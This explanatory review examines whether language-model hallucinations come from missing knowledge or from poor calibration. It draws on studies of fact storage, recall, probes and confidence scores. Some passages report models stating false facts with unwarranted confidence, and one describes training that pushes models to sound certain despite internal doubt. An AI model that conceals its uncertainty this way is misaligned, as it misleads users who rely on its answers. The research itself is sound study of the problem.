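# Hallucination in language models: capability limit or calibration failure, and what follows for floors on abstention

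## What would make a hallucination a capability limit or a calibration failure?

A language model is a program that writes text one word or word fragment at a time, calculating at each step how probable every possible next one is. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model gives high probability to text like that in a very large collection. All the model's information about the world is then stored in those numbers, and the text had no labels showing which sentences were true. During post-training, developers turn this "base model" into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers, then adjusting it further towards answers that human raters or automatic graders score highly. ChatGPT and Claude went through both stages.

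Language models sometimes state falsehoods as if they were facts, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

Their question was a closed-book factual one, meaning a short question with one right answer that the model must give from its parameters alone, without a search engine or documents. Although many assistants can now search the web, closed-book questions are still the cleanest place to study hallucination because bad search results can't cause the errors.

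There are two broad explanations for the birthday error. The model may have lacked the knowledge or the ability to tell a right date from a wrong one, or it may have had usable signs of doubt and answered anyway. The first problem calls for a more capable model, while developers could fix much of the second in existing models by changing how they train and score them.

### What counts as a hallucination

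The answer depends largely on how "hallucination" is defined. Some researchers count every wrong answer, while others count only confident errors, so that a wrong answer such as "I'm not certain, but perhaps 3 July" is a mistake but not a hallucination. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

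If every error counts as a hallucination, a model can hallucinate less only by knowing more or by abstaining, but if only confident errors count, it can also hedge. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) builds on that option by proposing faithful uncertainty, which means that the wording of each answer matches the model's internal confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that the usual accuracy score treats a confident wrong answer the same as a wrong answer given with suitable doubt.

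A hallucination here is a plausible falsehood that the model states without any sign of doubt. This narrower definition suits this question better because the dispute is about unadmitted doubt, and under the broader definition a falsehood would count as a hallucination even if the model admitted doubt. When the model invents a specific detail without a good basis, such as a date or a title, the hallucination is also a fabrication.

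Some cases are still hard to classify. Kim and colleagues put each question to a model in many equivalent wordings. If the model never answers correctly but expresses doubt under at least one wording, they classify the question as uncertainty rather than hallucination. But a user who asked once and got a wrong date with no sign of doubt would still call it a hallucination.

Abstention means declining to answer because the answer may be wrong, as in "I don't know". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses the term more broadly to include hedged answers and refusals on safety grounds. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's plain-language companion to the Kalai paper, shows why both matter. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's older o4-mini model was right on 24%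 of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. Its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors.

Coverage also affects how error rates should be read. The newer model answered only 48% of the questions and got 26% of all questions wrong, so more than half of its answers were wrong (26 out of 48). An error rate therefore needs a stated denominator, either all questions or only the answered ones, because the two rates can differ considerably for the same model.

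### The case for each side

The capability position starts from the fact that a model cannot give information it does not have. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) describes hallucinations as the incorrect answers that models produce when they "lack knowledge or capability". Honesty cannot supply a date that was missing from the training text, whereas more knowledge turns wrong answers into right ones. Yona and colleagues argue that most progress on factual questions has come from newer models holding more facts, with much smaller gains in awareness of which facts they hold. They also conjecture that models may be unable to fully separate their correct answers from their errors, which would make recognizing their own limits a capability that models have only in part.

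Defenders of the calibration position reply that ignorance explains why a model fails to give the right date, but not why it gives a date at all. DeepSeek-V3 could have answered "I don't know", and its instructions asked for something close to that. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, write that hallucination on SimpleQA "is not merely a capability limit". Their evidence is that every model in the original SimpleQA study stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. OpenAI adds that a small model may find it easier to know its limits than a large one. A model that knows no Māori can say so when asked a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be in its answer.

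Hu and colleagues call their framework diagnostic rather than causal, and do not claim that miscalibration is the sole root of the failures they list. This caution is sensible, because several different faults inside a model could produce the gap between confidence and accuracy that can be measured in its answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is an estimate of the probability that one particular answer is right. A model may put it into words ("I'm 90% sure"), or researchers may extract it, for instance from the probabilities the model assigns or from how often it repeats the same answer. Confidence calibration asks whether those numbers are honest on average: among answers given with confidence *p*, a share *p* should be correct. Weather forecasters face the same test. A good one sees rain on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. (Learning theorists also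 speak of calibration when a model gives classes of text the same total probability as they have in the training distribution. That is generative calibration, a different property.)

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

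A well-calibrated model can still discriminate poorly between its right and wrong answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, assigns 60% confidence to every answer, and gets 60 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't distinguish the 60 right answers from the 40 wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.5. Yona and colleagues use a similar example to argue that calibration is the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to eliminate errors.

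Real models fall between that one and a model whose confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. Consider a second invented model that also gets 60 of 100 questions right. It assigns 80% confidence to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 40% confidence to the other 50, of which 20 are right. Its calibration is again perfect. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,200 of these pairs and ties in 1,000. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71. The model's confidence is informative, but 10 of its wrong answers have 80% confidence and 20 of its right answers have only 40%.

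This distinction somewhat weakens the evidence on the calibration side. A model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is overconfident in the way Hu and colleagues describe. Training it to report 60% instead would completely fix its calibration but leave it no better at picking out its errors. OpenAI's statement that being calibrated takes much less computation than being accurate may well be true, but it is compatible with Yona and colleagues' conjecture, which concerns discrimination. The Māori example is an easy case of discrimination because the model only has to recognise a whole language that it lacks. Picking out one wrong date among a thousand plausible ones is much harder.

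### Three faults behind one wrong date

At least three separate faults can cause a hallucination, so "capability limit or calibration failure" is a poor pair of options.

A model has a knowledge gap when it has not stored a fact, or has stored it but cannot recall it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases because a missing fact calls for larger models or broader training data, whereas a fact the model has stored but cannot recall calls for changes after pretraining. *CalibraRL* (2026) notes that a single wrong answer does not show that the knowledge is absent.

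A discrimination gap means that no signal in the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones well enough. The separation needed depends on how many errors the user can tolerate.

In unreported doubt, a model's internal signals mark an answer as doubtful, but the model answers as if it were sure. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes such cases as incentive errors, in which training or prompting has pushed the model towards confident-sounding answers although its internal signals may reflect uncertainty. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) found something similar in small models of Classical Chinese, English and Japanese. Unfamiliar topics had a detectable effect on the models' internal probabilities, but none of the models used significantly more words of doubt about them. Small models trained only to continue text are weak evidence about modern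 assistants, but these results show that a model can have an internal signal of uncertainty that doesn't appear in its text.

The discrimination gap is the one that fits both labels. It is a capability limit because the model cannot tell good answers from bad, and also a failure of self-knowledge because those answers are its own. People who agree on every measurement may therefore still disagree about which label to use.

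For example, suppose Marta Oldrey is an obscure bridge engineer born on 14 March. Someone asks a model for her birthday, and it answers 2 October without expressing any doubt.

If the training text never gave her birthday, rewording the question won't produce 14 March except by luck, and the remedy is better data or permission to look the date up. If the model did store the date, say from an obituary, but the question failed to retrieve it, rewording the question or letting the model reason at length before it answers may be enough. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* that a model without the knowledge should consult an outside source or abstain, while a model that has it may need only a better prompt.

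Neither story explains the flat tone. To explain it, suppose someone asks the question ten times and the model answers "2 October" nine times, as consistently as it gives the birthdays it has right. Its internal probabilities also look the same in both cases. This is a discrimination gap, and an instruction to abstain when in doubt won't prevent the wrong answer about Oldrey, because there is no measurable doubt to trigger it. A better signal would help, if anyone can find one, as would a check against an outside source. Failing that, the developer can have the model decline all questions about obscure birthdays, including those it would have answered correctly.

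Suppose instead that the ten attempts produce eight different dates, each stated with the same confidence. Comparing the answers shows that the model is uncertain. The remedy is to make it act on that uncertainty, through training and scoring that reward it for answering only when its chance of being right exceeds a stated threshold. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. Alternatively, a filter outside the model could compare the attempts and withhold the answer when they disagree. The three different dates that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai's birthday look like this kind of case, although three attempts are too few to be sure.

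A knowledge gap produces a hallucination only when combined with a second fault, either a discrimination gap or unreported doubt. A model that lacks the date but has good grounds for doubt can still answer "I don't know". More knowledge gives the second fault fewer chances to cause false statements, but does not necessarily fix it.

### Three ways to set a limit

The same care is necessary with proposals to make models abstain more, because people use similar words for three different things.

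Required abstention is the smallest share of a particular set of questions that a particular model must decline to keep its errors under a target. It depends on how much the model knows and on how well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

An abstention floor is a guaranteed minimum rate of abstention on a defined class of questions, whatever model is in use. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, claims a "capability-independent abstention floor" for a filter outside the model. With each of three models, the filter blocked 98 to 100 of 100 questions that had no supporting text.

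An error ceiling is a guaranteed maximum rate of wrong answers, which a system meets by abstaining as often as needed. A system that never answers meets every ceiling, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on coverage, the share of questions the system still answers.

The table shows how much these differ for the invented models above. Each model is right on 60 of 100 questions and perfectly calibrated. The target is for at most one in five of the answers given to be wrong. The last column shows the correct answers lost to abstention, which Yona and colleagues call the utility tax.

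| Confidence the model states | AUROC | Required abstention | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0.5 | 100% | 60 of 60 |
| 80% on half the questions, 40% on the other half | 0.71 | 50% | 20 of 60 |
| 100% on its right answers, 0% on its wrong ones | 1.0 | 25% | none |

Models with equal knowledge and equal calibration may need to abstain on anywhere from a quarter of the questions to all of them to meet the same error target. If the model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer must abstain on 50 of 100 questions, it has no basis for choosing which ones to drop. About 20 of its 50 remaining answers will be wrong, the same 40% error rate as before. The model meets the abstention floor, but its error rate is still well above the target and it loses half of its correct answers.

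A dispute about "minimum abstention" can therefore look simpler than it is. Showing that a filter can make any model abstain does not establish that the remaining answers are reliable. A weak model might have to decline almost every question to be reliable, but that finding does not rule out a guarantee; it means the model would answer very few questions under one. Both findings can hold for the same model on the same questions.

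## When a model gets a fact wrong, is the fact missing from the model?

For years the natural answer was yes, because factual errors concentrate on subjects that few people have written about, and larger models make fewer of them, as one would expect if small models had no room for obscure facts. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) is the classic evidence. It took questions from question-answering datasets such as TriviaQA and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents, and the paper found that the link was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

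However, a fact with few mentions may still be in the model, but stored too weakly for a bare question to bring it out. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) demonstrate such weak storage in *The Future of Facts*. They invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. During training, they tested whether each model could name the cure and whether it could tell the right cure from a wrong one. The models consistently learned to judge the answer before they could produce it. With too little training, they judged answers well above chance but still produced almost no right ones.

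### Testing storage and recall separately

Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark, WikiProfile, to find out how many errors come from missing facts and how many from failed recall. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which developers very probably include in their training text. An automated pipeline using Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro chose facts that are hard to guess and don't change over time. It then wrote the questions and used web search to discard any with more than one right answer.

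The paper illustrates the method with the first concert by the rock band Oasis, at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. Two questions test whether the model has stored ("encoded") the fact. The model gets the opening of the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the club's name, and must either complete the sentence or answer a question about it. Because this resembles its training text, the model has a good chance of producing a fact it has stored.

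Four more questions test whether the model can recall the fact without that help. Two direct questions ask where Oasis played their first show, one in wording close to Wikipedia's and the other as a user might put it. Two reverse questions ask which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The last four are multiple-choice versions of these.

Each model answered every question eight times, and Gemini-2.5-Pro graded the answers. A model passes a question if it gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as encoded if the model passes at least one of the two storage questions, and as known only if it passes all four direct and reverse questions. They measured knowledge with and without "thinking", the text a model generates to work towards an answer before giving it. They measured encoding only without thinking, so that a fact the model deduced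 wouldn't count as encoded.

Combining the two measures gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for four of the 13 models: Google's Gemini-3-Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, and two of Google's small open Gemma3 models, with 27 billion and 1 billion parameters.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma3-27b | Gemma3-1b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
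| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 98.1% of the facts and GPT-5 95.3%. With thinking on, missing facts explain about one in eight of Gemini-3-Pro's failures and one in four of GPT-5's. Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro had encoded but failed to recall 25.8% of all facts, and GPT-5 33.7%. These figures come from adding up the paper's table, and they support the 26–34% range in its results rather than the 25–33% in its introduction.

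In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, but only about 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mostly helps a model reach stored facts rather than deduce new ones. This is plausible for simple facts like these, although a model that lacks a fact probably also lacks the related facts it would need to deduce the missing one.

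They also conclude that making a model larger improves storage but not necessarily recall. In the Gemma3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% as models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, while the share of facts encoded but not directly recalled rose from about 14% to 40%. But the smaller model had few encoded facts to fail to recall. Among encoded facts, the share recalled directly rose from 6% in the smaller model to 47% in the larger one, so by that measure size improved recall as well as storage.

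### Rare facts and reversed questions

These results change how we should interpret the older finding about rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages in their study with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. In the strongest models, most rare facts on Wikipedia are encoded but harder to recall than popular ones. The three smallest Gemma3 models did not follow this pattern, and small models lack many more rare facts. The older explanation may well have been right for weaker models.

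Similarly, a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, a failure called the reversal curse. It may know that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk but fail to name the band that first played there. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts from direct questions but only 74% from reverse ones. But on multiple-choice questions, reverse versions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier.

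Calderon and colleagues infer that models have stored the link in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. This goes a little further than the evidence, because a model given "Oasis" as one of four bands can answer using the forward link, from each band to the club where it first played, without the backward one. The result still suggests that the model has stored the fact.

### How much of the gap comes from the test?

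A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two storage questions, but as known only if it passes all four knowledge questions. The tests differ because reproducing a fact once is evidence of storage, whereas knowledge should survive a change of wording. But this difference alone produces a gap between the two measures. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any question about any fact, independently of its other results and with or without the Wikipedia passage. It will encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts by this definition, but know only 0.9⁴ = 66%. About a third of the facts will seem stored but inaccessible, even though the passage made no difference.

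A model that fails one wording of a question is likely to fail the other too, so real results are not independent and the built-in gap is smaller than this. The direct questions give a better estimate. GPT-5 failed to recall 17% of its encoded facts on direct questions alone, compared with 35% when it had to pass the reverse questions as well, so about half of its recall gap comes from the reverse questions. A model that fails only the reverse questions may well answer correctly when someone asks where Oasis first played, even though WikiProfile counts the fact as unknown.

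The opening passage may also help a model guess. One WikiProfile fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the band Love and Money. The passage gives the band's city and founding year and names the three other founders, so a model that knows something about Scottish bands could perhaps work out the rest. The pipeline screened out the easiest guesses, and Gemma3-1b had encoded only 14% of the facts, which suggests that the passages don't simply give away the answers, but a larger model has more related knowledge to guess from.

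In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hint does more than help a model guess. They gave 16 open models the first token (a word or word fragment) of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions with answers longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Some of these corrections could still be guesses, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris.

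For four of the models, they compared the right first token with a wrong one that fitted the same type of answer and had a similar probability. They used only questions where the right token was not among the model's own likely candidates. If the right token helped only by narrowing the options, the models should have been equally confident continuing from either token. Instead, they were more confident after the right one on 60–67% of questions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So some of the corrected answers reflect stored knowledge, but the margin is small enough that many could still be guesses.

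Facts from Wikipedia are also easy for models to store because Wikipedia is so prominent in training data. Davidson and colleagues tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on facts from 2002 to 2024 with very different coverage, including closing prices of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery. Where coverage was thinnest, the models could neither produce the right answer nor recognise it. With more coverage they began to recognise it, and with more still they could produce it. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. The models did not reliably produce the winning lottery numbers for any year. For facts like these, missing knowledge is still the best explanation, and the 95–98% from WikiProfile does not apply.

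WikiProfile also reveals little about abstention. The prompt told models to respond only with the answer, and replies of "I don't know" didn't count toward the grade. A model that named the right club once and declined seven times would get a perfect grade on that question. Calderon and colleagues left a fact out of a model's results if the model gave no gradable answer to either question in a pair, such as the two direct ones. They got nearly the same percentages when they handled these replies in other ways, so the choice hardly affects their conclusions about storage. But because the models were under pressure to answer, the results can't show how often a model with a recall failure would have abstained if allowed to.

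### Answers that a model holds but never gives

Calderon and colleagues judge a model only by what it writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, had another model mark them right or wrong, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

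They then scored every answer externally and internally. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. The internal score comes from a probe, a simple classifier that the researchers trained to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is right. Under any score, a model's knowledge of a fact is the share of right–wrong pairs of answers in which the right one scores higher. A model has hidden knowledge if this share is higher under the internal score than under every external one. All three models had hidden knowledge, with an average relative gap of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

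One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. In 1,000 attempts it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The candidates included two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight right-wrong pairs. Gemma's output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of the pairs, its "True" scores did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

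On about 7% of questions, a model gave no right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one. Such knowledge is hard to use, because the probe can only choose among the answers it is given. When it picked from the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been on the list.

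The evidence for hidden knowledge is stronger across many questions than for any single fact. *On the Tip of the Tongue: Why LLMs Hallucinate Answers They Can Decode* (2026) compared three methods of reading answers from the activations of fairly small models. The methods gave similar estimates of how often a right answer was readable when the model gave a wrong one, but their results differed on many individual questions. The paper warns against treating a readable answer as the model's belief, since later stages of processing may change or suppress it. *Inside-Out* leaves open whether much larger models have as much hidden knowledge.

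### Why thinking helps, and when it doesn't

Surprisingly, thinking helps models answer questions that have no steps to work through, such as where Oasis first played. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared the same models with thinking on and off and found two reasons. One is that thinking gives the model extra computation. When they replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without thinking. The benefit levelled off and then shrank as the filler grew longer.

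The other reason is that models recall related facts as they think, and these lead to the answer. For example, details of Oasis's early days in Manchester might lead to the Boardwalk. When the researchers extracted the recalled facts and gave them to the model with thinking off, it recovered most of the gain from thinking. But the model may also invent related facts, and when its thinking contained invented facts, its answer was substantially more likely to be wrong.

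Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how often GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models gave the right prices, scores and lottery numbers. This may be because few related facts lead to a particular number.

Training can also improve recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models don't produce their best reasoning on factual questions by default, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, can improve it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that after such training, a model reliably gives right answers that it gave only rarely before. The training can't reward an answer that the model never gives, so the most deeply hidden facts in *Inside-Out* would stay inaccessible unless another method first got the model to produce them.

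Training on other material makes recall worse. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model for a specialist field cut its TriviaQA score from 65% to 44%, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady. The multiple-choice tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so this comparison alone can't show that the lost trivia were still in the model. Davidson and colleagues ran a better test by following the same invented facts throughout. When they then trained their models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the old answers collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and then levelled off.

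### Should a model abstain on a fact it holds but cannot reach?

A fact counts as missing if the model can't retrieve it when it has to answer. A user who asks which band first played at the Boardwalk and gets the wrong name is equally misled whether or not the model had "Oasis" stored. Abstention should depend on the chance that the model's answer is right, and a stored fact raises that chance only if the model can retrieve it. Abstaining on a recall failure also doesn't add to the utility tax, because the model would have given a wrong answer anyway.

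Before abstaining, though, the model can try thinking, which may help it recall a stored fact. GPT-5 recalled 62% of WikiProfile's facts without thinking and up to 84% with it, so many abstentions without thinking would be premature. How often a model needs to abstain therefore depends on how much computation it is allowed to use as well as on what it has stored.

A model answering a question on its own lacks the hints and reference answers that researchers use to find its stored facts. Sok and colleagues tried 36 possible first characters for each answer from Llama-3.1 8B, then selected among the results using the model's own confidence. The candidates included a right answer for two-thirds of the questions, but accuracy improved only about as much as with beam search, a standard method that tracks several likely answers at once. The model was usually more confident in its own wrong start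 than in the right one. Gemma's preference for BMW also shows that a model can store the right answer and still confidently give a wrong one.

Abstaining is easier than finding the right answer, since the model only has to detect that its answer is doubtful. In all 16 models that Sok and colleagues tested, errors were more common when the model spread its probability over many first tokens. On the English questions, this spread predicted errors with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.85, which ranges from weak to fairly good.

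A model that abstains well on one form of question may not do so on another. GPT 5.4 Nano, the smallest GPT 5.4 model that Davidson and colleagues tested, declined most requests to produce facts with little coverage, on which its accuracy was close to zero. It declined less often when asked to judge a proposed answer to the same kind of question.

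## Can a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

To abstain well, a model needs a score that is usually lower for its wrong answers than for its right ones. Researchers can obtain this score in several ways, and the same model can look much better or worse depending on the method.

### Ways to read confidence from a model

The score that takes the least computation is the probability the model assigned to its answer while generating it. An answer usually has several tokens, so researchers multiply their probabilities, average them or take the lowest. All three methods mix uncertainty about the fact with uncertainty about the wording. For example, a model may put all its probability on answers that name Paris as the capital of France, but split it between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

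Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, got around this by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. A language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the groups:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

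Here pᵢ is the probability of group i, which researchers can estimate from the group's share of the samples. Suppose a model answers the question about Marta Oldrey's birthday ten times, never in the same words twice:

| Meaning | Sampled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October | "2 October"; "October 2nd"; "She was born on 2 October"; "It's 2 October"; "Oldrey's birthday is October 2" | 0.5 |
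| 14 March | "14 March"; "March 14th"; "She was born on 14 March" | 0.3 |
| 9 June | "9 June"; "Her birthday is 9 June" | 0.2 |

If a model gives ten differently worded answers to a question, and five share one meaning, three share another and two share a third, the semantic entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give ln 10, or about 2.30. That method would also give 2.30 for a model that wrote 2 October in ten different ways, even though its semantic entropy is zero.

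The method sometimes groups answers wrongly. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 Chat answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The method put these in different groups and so flagged a right answer as doubtful. A more serious limit is that it can't detect an error the model repeats. If nine of the ten answers about Oldrey meant 2 October, semantic entropy would be 0.33, the same as for a correct date repeated nine times. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and aim only to detect errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

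Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is in its answer, as a percentage, which works even when the company gives outsiders no access to the model's probabilities. A variant, P(True), is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

Finally, researchers can train a probe on the model's activations, as Gekhman and colleagues did in *Inside-Out*. A probe can detect information that never reaches the output, but training it requires answers already marked right or wrong, and outsiders can't use one on closed models such as GPT or Claude.

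### Calibration before and after post-training

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested three early language models, T5, BART and GPT-2, and found them poorly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave their answers did not match how often those answers were right. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions when the questions were in the right format. Anthropic also trained models to predict whether they would know an answer, without showing them any proposed answer. These predictions partly carried over to new tasks, but were less well calibrated there.

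*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared two OpenAI models on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. On the questions where GPT-4 gave its chosen options an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

Yona and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 as part of the evidence that base models have well-calibrated signals of uncertainty and that post-training degrades them.

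Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested this in more than 650 experiments for *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. The experiments covered trivia and mathematics questions and models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They checked how often that group's answer was right. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with under a billion parameters, and more accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

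Pretraining produces this calibration even though it never requires a model to state its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute it to the pretraining penalty for giving low probability to the text that actually comes next. Suppose that on some set of questions a model puts 70% of its probability on its top answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could reduce its penalty by moving a little probability away from its top answers. Pretraining tends to find easy improvements like this one, so the overconfidence should not last. But the improvement is easy only if the model can estimate how likely it is to give each answer before it writes the first word.

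They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its penalty. It is still a conjecture that pretraining finds these adjustments, but their experiments support it. Models that could easily learn to predict their own spread of answers were also better calibrated.

The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after training with a different objective, and many of the post-trained models were overconfident. Three versions of Mistral 7B help show the cause. The base model was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version trained on example answers with the same kind of penalty as in pretraining. The third, trained to favour preferred answers over rejected ones, was significantly worse calibrated.

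Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration on mathematics, where a model can't predict its answer before working it out. Base models became underconfident on grade-school problems. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples.

These results support the calibration position in one respect. Small base models lack a great deal of knowledge and are still well calibrated, so ignorance alone does not make a model overconfident. Much of the overconfidence seems to come from post-training. But post-training could distort confidence without destroying the information in it. If it turned every 60% into 90% and every 80% into 97%, the model would be badly overconfident. Its confidence would still rank its answers in the same order, though, and anyone with a set of graded answers could convert the numbers back.

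### Frontier models in 2026

For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The models stated their confidence in each answer as a percentage. They were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with a right answer counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and guessing at random while always stating 25% scores about 0.19.

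Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best model score, 0.103 (lower is better). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, scored 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting chance-level confidence.

A good Brier score requires both calibration and discrimination, though. The invented model that states 60% on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.24, which is also worse than the guesser's. The leaders' results are therefore more impressive, but a bad score doesn't by itself show overconfidence. There is direct evidence that Flash-Lite was overconfident, mostly on the spatial and book questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories, and its percentages clearly separated its right answers from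 its wrong ones.

Calibration can differ widely between tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had to tell AI-generated portraits from real ones, its average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. But in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models as question-answering agents, the same model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition of that test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

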